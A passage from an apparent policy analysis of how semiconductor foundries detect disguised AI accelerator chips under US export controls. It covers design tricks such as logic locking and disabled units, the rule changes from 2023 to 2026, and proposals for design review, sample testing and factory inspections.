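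The links between dies are the main evidence left in the design file, though a die sold on its own may also have such a link, as Biren's BR104 did. SemiAnalysis argued that packaging companies in China could take BR104s apart and rebuild them as BR100s, so the United States should also restrict the smaller BR104 and unpackaged wafers. Nobody has reported that a company has rebuilt BR104s this way.

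A buyer can also connect thousands of weaker chips through an ordinary network instead of joining them in a package. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that export controls rest on the assumption that someone can detect this kind of pooling but provide no way to do it. The foundry has even less chance of detecting it, because the chips really are as weak as the designer said.

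### Capability that is switched off

Designers routinely disable parts of a die, but this is a problem for an export check because testing a finished sample won't reveal the disabled blocks. The foundry could measure the sample accurately and still be wrong about how the rest of the batch will perform once someone re-enables them.

Switching units off also lowers a chip's performance density. BIS has told exporters that the area of a logic die includes the whole die, including on-chip memory. The H20 has the same area as the H100, but its density is only 2.9, compared with about 19 for the H100.

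The design file contains the whole circuit, including any disabled multipliers, so the foundry can count them. But the foundry can't determine whether the designer will keep them off. The layout may include fuses that could disable them permanently, but those are normally set after the wafer is finished. The foundry would need to inspect the parts afterward or get a statement from the company that set the fuses.

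This is an expensive way for an honest designer to comply, because it pays for a large die and sells only a small part of the die's performance. The arrangement is more useful to a dishonest designer, the kind the foundry should worry about, because that designer pays for the same die but expects to recover the rest of the performance.

### Circuits that are hard to read

Researchers have spent years developing ways to hide a circuit's function, but they were trying to protect honest designers from dishonest foundries. *A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (Pagliarini, 2021) describes how such a foundry might copy the design, make extra chips to sell, or add malicious circuits. With a disguised AI chip the roles are reversed, because the designer is hiding the chip's function from a foundry that is trying to obey the law.

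A foundry checking for AI chips has an easier task than a thief copying a design, because it only needs to know roughly how many multipliers the chip has. A thief needs a complete, working copy, so the designer can stop the thief by hiding even a small but essential part.

**Camouflage** makes different logic gates look alike. Pagliarini describes a gate that can work as a NAND, a NOR or an XOR, depending on which of its vertical contacts connect one layer to the next and which are dummies that stop short. Somebody photographing a finished chip might not be able to tell the real contacts from the dummies, although Pagliarini doubts that this would fool the best laboratories. It could not fool the foundry, which has to know which contacts to leave unfinished. Modern processes form the contacts and the wires above them in one step, so the dummies would probably need extra masks and steps, and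 asking for them would show the foundry which gates the customer wanted to hide.

A designer can use **logic locking** without the foundry's help. The designer adds gates, often XORs, that each take one bit of a secret key. If the bit is wrong, the gate inverts a signal and the circuit gives wrong answers. The designer loads the right key after manufacture and never tells the foundry what it is. Sixty-four XOR gates of about ten transistors each would add only about 7% to the transistor count of the benchmark 16-bit multiplier, which has 8,942. Another version adds false starting states to the chip's control logic, and Pagliarini says it can have almost no effect on area, power or speed.

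Attacks have often defeated locking. In a 2015 evaluation that Pagliarini cites, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik attacked 441 locked circuits and recovered working keys for 418. Their software looked for an input on which two possible keys gave different outputs, checked the correct output on an unlocked chip, and discarded every key that gave a wrong one. It repeated this until all the remaining keys gave the same output for every input. Researchers have since proposed stronger locks and further attacks.

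A foundry making a new chip has no unlocked sample to check answers against, so it might not be able to recover the key. It could still count the multipliers, because a locked multiplier keeps nearly all its original gates, including the long chains of adders, and still appears thousands of times in the layout. An engineer could be fairly sure that a block is a multiplier without proving it. Locking mainly makes the proof harder, because the software would have to find a key that makes the block multiply.

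In **split manufacturing**, one foundry makes the transistors and another adds most of the wiring, so the first never sees how everything connects. This would hide a great deal, but Pagliarini calls the need for unfinished wafers an "enormous drawback", because foundries normally deliver complete ones. The designer would have to ask for an exception and explain why. The designer would also need a second foundry that could align its wiring with transistors from an advanced process, and few could do that.

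A variation called split-chip avoids unfinished wafers by dividing the circuit into two complete dies. Pagliarini recommends having the trusted foundry make the control circuits and the other foundry, which has better transistors, make the circuits for heavy computation. For a disguised accelerator, this would send the multipliers to the foundry the designer wants to hide them from.

**Reconfigurable logic** is the most effective way to hide a function, because the function doesn't exist until the owner programs the chip. Pagliarini mentions it as an emerging method, but it is impractical for an AI chip. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) found that ordinary logic took about 35 times as much area on a reconfigurable chip as on a fixed one, and ran three to four times slower. On a 7 nm process, the fixed multipliers for a TPP of 4,800 might take about 7 square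 millimetres at 2 GHz. At those ratios, the reconfigurable version would need roughly 900 square millimetres even without memory, which is more than the largest die that standard equipment can print. Commercial programmable chips avoid this problem by including ready-made multipliers, but the foundry can count those.

### What a disguise costs

At almost no cost, a designer can misstate a chip's speed or leave part of the chip switched off, and the buyer still gets all the performance. Both disguises depend on the foundry trusting the customer's claims or a sample's behavior, and they fail if the foundry counts the circuits in the design file. A false label is cheap too, but it is useful only for chips of moderate speed. Dividing the chip costs somewhat more and requires a packaging company that is dishonest or badly informed.

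Hiding the multipliers themselves is much harder. Logic locking is practical, but the foundry can still count them. Camouflage and split manufacturing need the foundry's cooperation, and reconfigurable logic sacrifices the speed that made the chip worth disguising.

| Disguise | Evidence it makes unreliable | Evidence that remains | Cost to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False performance figures | Datasheets and declarations | Number of multipliers, die area, transistor count, claims made to buyers | Almost none, apart from the legal risk |
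| Presenting the chip as another product | Declared use, and legal status below a TPP of 4,800 | Missing features, memory interfaces, order size, buyers | A few extra circuits, and a TPP below 4,800 |
| Smaller dies joined later | Area, transistor count and TPP of each die | Links between dies, performance density, the packaging company's drawings and records | More complicated packaging, partly offset by less wasted silicon |
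| Capability switched off | Datasheets and tests on samples | The complete circuit, die area, transistor count | Almost none if the designer can restore it, otherwise most of the lost performance |
| Circuits that are hard to read | Recognition of gates and proof of what a block does | Repeated arrays, die area, memory interfaces, unusual requests to the foundry | Small for locking, prohibitive for reconfigurable logic |

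## Judging the customer instead of the chip

Over three years, US officials gave foundries less and less discretion to judge a chip and more work in finding out who was behind it. They could instead have told foundries to count the chip's multipliers, since a designer can hardly hide a large array of them from the foundry that makes it.

| Date | What the foundry had to work out | What happened then |
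|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Whether an order showed warning signs of a restricted chip | It asked questions and might apply for a licence |
| November 2024 (TSMC only) | Whether a chip of 7 nm or below for China could run AI applications | It had to stop shipping |
| January 2025 | Whether the designer was vetted or the transistor count was low | If neither, it needed a licence |
| November 2026 | Also where the designer and its ultimate parent are | Some designers' chips need a licence even if the count is low |

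### How the burden of proof moved

According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS meant its October 2023 warning signs to help foundries identify restricted designs. One sign was a high transistor count combined with HBM. When a design shows a warning sign, the foundry still has to question the customer and decide whether to believe the answers. Sophgo, which was ordering dies from TSMC in this period, could probably have given convincing answers.

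The Commerce Department's order to TSMC in November 2024, about a month after TSMC reported the diverted dies, gave the foundry less discretion. Reuters reported that the order came in an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a rule. The letter was quick to issue but bound only TSMC, and it still relied on TSMC to judge which Chinese designs were for AI and which were for phones or cars. Such letters are not normally public, so outsiders can't tell how this one distinguished between them.

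The January 2025 rule removed that decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that any logic chip from the 16/14 nm generation or later was a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can apply this presumption knowing only the process node, and someone else must then show that the chip is harmless. The rule took effect on 16 January, and foundries had to meet some of its obligations by the end of that month, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

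By itself, the presumption would have covered nearly every modern phone, laptop and car processor, so BIS provided three ways to overcome it. Wilson Sonsini describes these as a means of excluding "low-risk transactions". In ArentFox Schiff's summary, the foundry can accept a datasheet or similar statement from a designer that BIS has approved or that qualifies as "authorized". If the designer has neither status, the foundry can package the die itself, outside China and other embargoed destinations, and attest that the finished part is below the transistor limit. Alternatively, an approved packaging company can package the die and make that attestation.

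BIS accepted a datasheet because somebody had first checked the company that wrote it. On the two transistor routes, the designer could be unknown to BIS, but a company that BIS trusted had to measure the silicon.

To join the approved list, a designer applies to the End-User Review Committee, a group of US agencies that also decides which companies go on the Entity List. The approved list includes Nvidia and other US designers, as well as the Taiwanese companies MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China. Approvals have taken longer than BIS planned. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (April 2026) moved the application deadline to 31 December, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers, which is few compared with TSMC's more than 500 customers, though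 many of those use only older nodes.

Designers that apply by the deadline can count as authorized for another 180 days. Some could therefore lose that status in mid-2027 if the committee is still considering their applications.

### The rule of November 2026

The Biden administration issued the foundry rule in its last days, together with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. CSIS describes the two rules as working together. The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, but it kept and tightened the foundry rule.

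It did so in a rule that is mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The press release from BIS (2026) doesn't mention foundries. It says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the text on 16 November, three days before it took effect, and will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

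The presumption did not change, but some designers can no longer use the transistor routes. 이 reports that a designer cannot use them if it or its ultimate parent is in one of three US country groups (D:1, D:4 and D:5) or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The groups include China, Russia, Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

| Designer | Can the foundry rely on its datasheet? | Can a low transistor count clear the chip? |
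|---|---|---|
| Approved | Yes | Not needed |
| Authorized, such as an unlisted company in Taiwan with no Chinese parent | Yes, while the status lasts | Yes |
| Neither, and outside the affected countries | No | Yes |
| Neither, and in an affected country or with its ultimate parent there | No | No |

Designers in the last row need a licence or an exception, even for a chip that everybody agrees is harmless. For designers elsewhere, the presumption now matters less than it did on paper, because the same rule removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement.

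The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its summary of the rule that the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries. In January 2025, BIS had aimed to find technical tests that would work even if the customer lied. BIS doesn't say in the summary that those tests had failed or that anyone had diverted a chip that passed them. But a licence application now shows officials the designer, the chip and the intended recipient before anything ships, whereas the foundries' quarterly reports can arrive months afterwards.

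According to the summary, foreign foundries must now also look past the name on the order and check whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer.

### What the foundries did

TSMC reacted within days. Two people familiar with its guidance told Reuters that TSMC was halting affected orders at 16 nm and below until the customers obtained US licences. The Straits Times reported that affected Chinese designers could generally still use TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm processes, but only for chips that need neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

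The presumption doesn't cover those older nodes, so TSMC's conditions go further than it requires. TSMC has not publicly explained them. One possible reason is that an old-node die can still be part of an AI product. A 28 nm die could contain the memory interfaces for faster dies that another foundry makes, much as the base dies in AMD's MI300X contain them for the compute dies stacked on top.

TSMC's staff also have to look more closely at where customers operate, who their major shareholders are, who packages their dies and how the dies are shipped. These checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. TSMC has confirmed only that it will comply with the new rules.

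Less is known about Samsung. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, relays a Financial Times report that Samsung had told Chinese customers it would pause some shipments until it had licences. The Financial Times named Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as Samsung customers, but the pause did not cover everything Samsung makes for them, and its size is unconfirmed. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, cites a Seoul Economic Daily report that Samsung had halted shipments to both, without saying that the halt was partial. Faisal's article is a digest of other outlets' reporting, so it doesn't establish which account is right.

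According to reports in the same digest, the rule affects Xiaomi and many Chinese developers of car chips, and TSMC also put some non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed their orders. That fits the text of the rule, which treats a Brazilian or Singaporean designer without approval the same as a Chinese one.

Some Chinese phone brands are more exposed than others. A brand that buys its processors from MediaTek depends on an approved designer, whose datasheets TSMC can still accept. Xiaomi designs some of its own processors. Its XRING O1, a 3 nm processor released in 2025, has 19 billion transistors by the company's count, and its AI unit performs 44 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, the unit's TPP is about 350, less than a quarter of the lowest limit in entry 3A090. Until November, a transistor count could have cleared a chip like this, but such a chip now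 needs a licence.

Car chips are harder to dismiss as false alarms. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese designer of driver-assistance chips, advertises 560 trillion operations a second for its Journey 6P. If that figure is for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, the chip's TPP is 4,480, just under the main threshold of 4,800. At that level, the chip's legal status depends on its intended market, which a foundry can't determine from the die.

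Faisal reports that shipments already on their way on 19 November may continue under the old terms until 21 December, though Morrison Foerster notes that this protection is conditional. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

### Is the owner a better test than the circuit?

US rules treat identical chips differently depending on whose they are, so a foundry has to find out who owns the designer even if it can read the circuit perfectly. Once it knows the owner, it can often decide without opening the design file. The warning sign with Phytium was in its ownership records rather than its chip layout.

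The transistor routes could also clear a fast chip on an honest count. Alibaba's Hanguang 800, for example, has only 17 billion transistors. BIS therefore had reason to close those routes even if it suspected no one of lying.

But this is only an argument against counting transistors. Examining the chip by counting its multipliers would have exposed the Hanguang 800. Customers can cheaply falsify what they write about a chip, and they also supply the ownership records. A nominee shareholder costs much less than a new set of masks. The rule therefore makes the foundry rely less on the chip itself, which is the one piece of evidence a dishonest customer can't alter after ordering.

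Defenders of the rule can answer that the foundry no longer has to judge the ownership evidence alone. A licence application sends the evidence to officials who can also consult intelligence reports and other foundries' records. They have more to go on than a salesperson searching online, but this helps only if the foundry recognizes that it needs to apply.

The most visible objection is that licensing could delay ordinary products. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expects the United States to license most consumer phone chips but warns that delays could disrupt production, according to 박. US rules generally give agencies 90 days to decide on an application or escalate it. A phone sells best in its first year, and a 90-day delay could take up a quarter of that time. The bureau has had trouble keeping up with applications from designers, which is a reason to doubt that it will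 usually be faster.

BIS could reduce the delay by exempting chips that are clearly weak, but it would need a better measure than transistor count. The Semiconductor Industry Association requested an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, but that wouldn't help Xiaomi, whose processor has nearly twice as many. Raising the limit to 20 billion would exempt both Xiaomi's processor and the Hanguang 800. A limit based on the number of multipliers could distinguish between them.

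A hidden owner is a more serious problem because it defeats the rule completely. Suppose a Chinese company sets up a designer in Taiwan and uses local nominees as shareholders. If the foundry doesn't find the real owner, the designer keeps the transistor routes. It may also qualify as authorized, in which case the foundry can rely on the designer's datasheet, which is the weakest check, and nobody has to measure the chip.

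The 31 December deadline should narrow this gap, since a designer that wants to keep authorized status will have to apply to the End-User Review Committee, and lying to a committee of US agencies is riskier than lying to a supplier. But the front customer can still rely on the transistor test instead and order a chip like the Hanguang 800.

Split ownership can also make a designer's ultimate parent hard to identify. The parent is easy to name if one Chinese company owns 80% of the designer, but if three Chinese funds own 30% each, the foundry will find Chinese ownership and there may be no single parent. A separate BIS rule from September 2025 would cover some cases by extending the restrictions on listed companies to businesses in which they own at least half. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027.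 In the meantime, a listed owner is a strong warning sign but doesn't automatically bring the subsidiary under the same restrictions.

The rule also weakens foundries' reasons to examine designs. TSMC gains nothing by analysing an affected Chinese design if the result can't clear the order, and it has the datasheet for an approved designer's chip. Examination is most useful for customers with hidden owners, but TSMC doesn't know which customers those are. Examining every design is expensive and can create a legal problem, because a foundry that finds 100,000 multipliers in a supposed router chip then has to act on the discovery.

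The broad legal meaning of "knowledge" limits how much a foundry gains by not looking, and foundries still have a general duty to run technical checks on some customers. But without a prescribed test, they have little idea how much checking is enough, so most will probably do what their competitors do.

### Other ways to check a chip

An independent reviewer could examine design files in confidence and tell the foundry only whether a chip is above the limits. The designer would give the reviewer its file, the highest clock rate it permits and the packaging plan. The reviewer's software would count the multipliers, calculate the TPP and generate geometric checksums of the layout. Before adding its own dummy shapes, the foundry could use the checksums to confirm that it had the design the reviewer approved. One specialist team could serve every foundry, and no foundry would lose customers by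 being the first to ask for a review.

Parts of this already exist. Exporters can ask BIS for a formal classification, though the bureau works mainly from specifications. The US Department of Defense has laboratories that inspect chips for tampering. No government is publicly known to review layouts for AI export controls. Chinese designers would be reluctant to send their most valuable files to a US laboratory, and BIS might not trust a laboratory the designers preferred. A reviewer with hundreds of unreleased designs would also be an obvious target for spies.

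Testing finished samples reveals less of a designer's secrets. A laboratory can run large multiplications at each bit length and raise the clock rate until errors appear. Since January 2026, BIS has required such testing, done independently in the United States, before chips of roughly the H200's class can be exported to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the laboratory chooses a representative sample from each batch and may not be controlled by a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

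A sample can be fairly small. If 5% of a large batch were faster than declared, 59 chips chosen at random would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only 1% were faster, the laboratory would need 299 chips for the same chance. But the method works best for a company like Nvidia, which sells its chips openly. A front customer could submit samples with some multipliers switched off, so the laboratory would also need a count of the multipliers from the design file.

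Teardowns of products on the market don't depend on the customer's cooperation. TechInsights found TSMC's die in a Huawei processor this way, but it is a private company that chose its own targets. Foundries or governments could pay for regular teardowns of new accelerators, servers and network switches. A foundry could identify its own dies quickly by comparing photographs with its stored layouts.

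The main weakness is delay. If TSMC shipped 2.9 million dies to Sophgo at an even rate from January 2023 to September 2024, discovery a year earlier would have stopped about 1.7 million of them. Chips in a military computer may never reach the market, and a careful buyer could keep diverted dies in its own data centres.

Under an international agreement to limit AI development, inspectors would have to account for every AI chip, whoever ordered it, so that no country could build up a hidden stock. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring the chip supply chain for this purpose and having the chips keep records of large training runs. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil and colleagues include inspections of chip factories among ten possible methods and note that such inspections need the host country's consent.

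Inspectors at a factory could count the wafers going in and the working dies coming out, but the factory could still hide working dies by reporting them as scrap. Suppose 10,000 wafers hold 900,000 dies, and 55% of them work. If the factory reported 50%, it could remove 45,000 working dies without leaving a gap in its records. To prevent this, inspectors would need to test some of the rejected dies or watch the factory destroy them.

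No country has accepted inspections like these, and no agreement on AI requires them. The nearest precedents are the International Atomic Energy Agency's accounting for nuclear material and inspections of chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has procedures for protecting trade secrets. Inspectors can weigh and analyse uranium to find out what they have, but a wafer of accelerators weighs the same as a wafer of phone processors, so they would still need to see the design files to know which dies to count.
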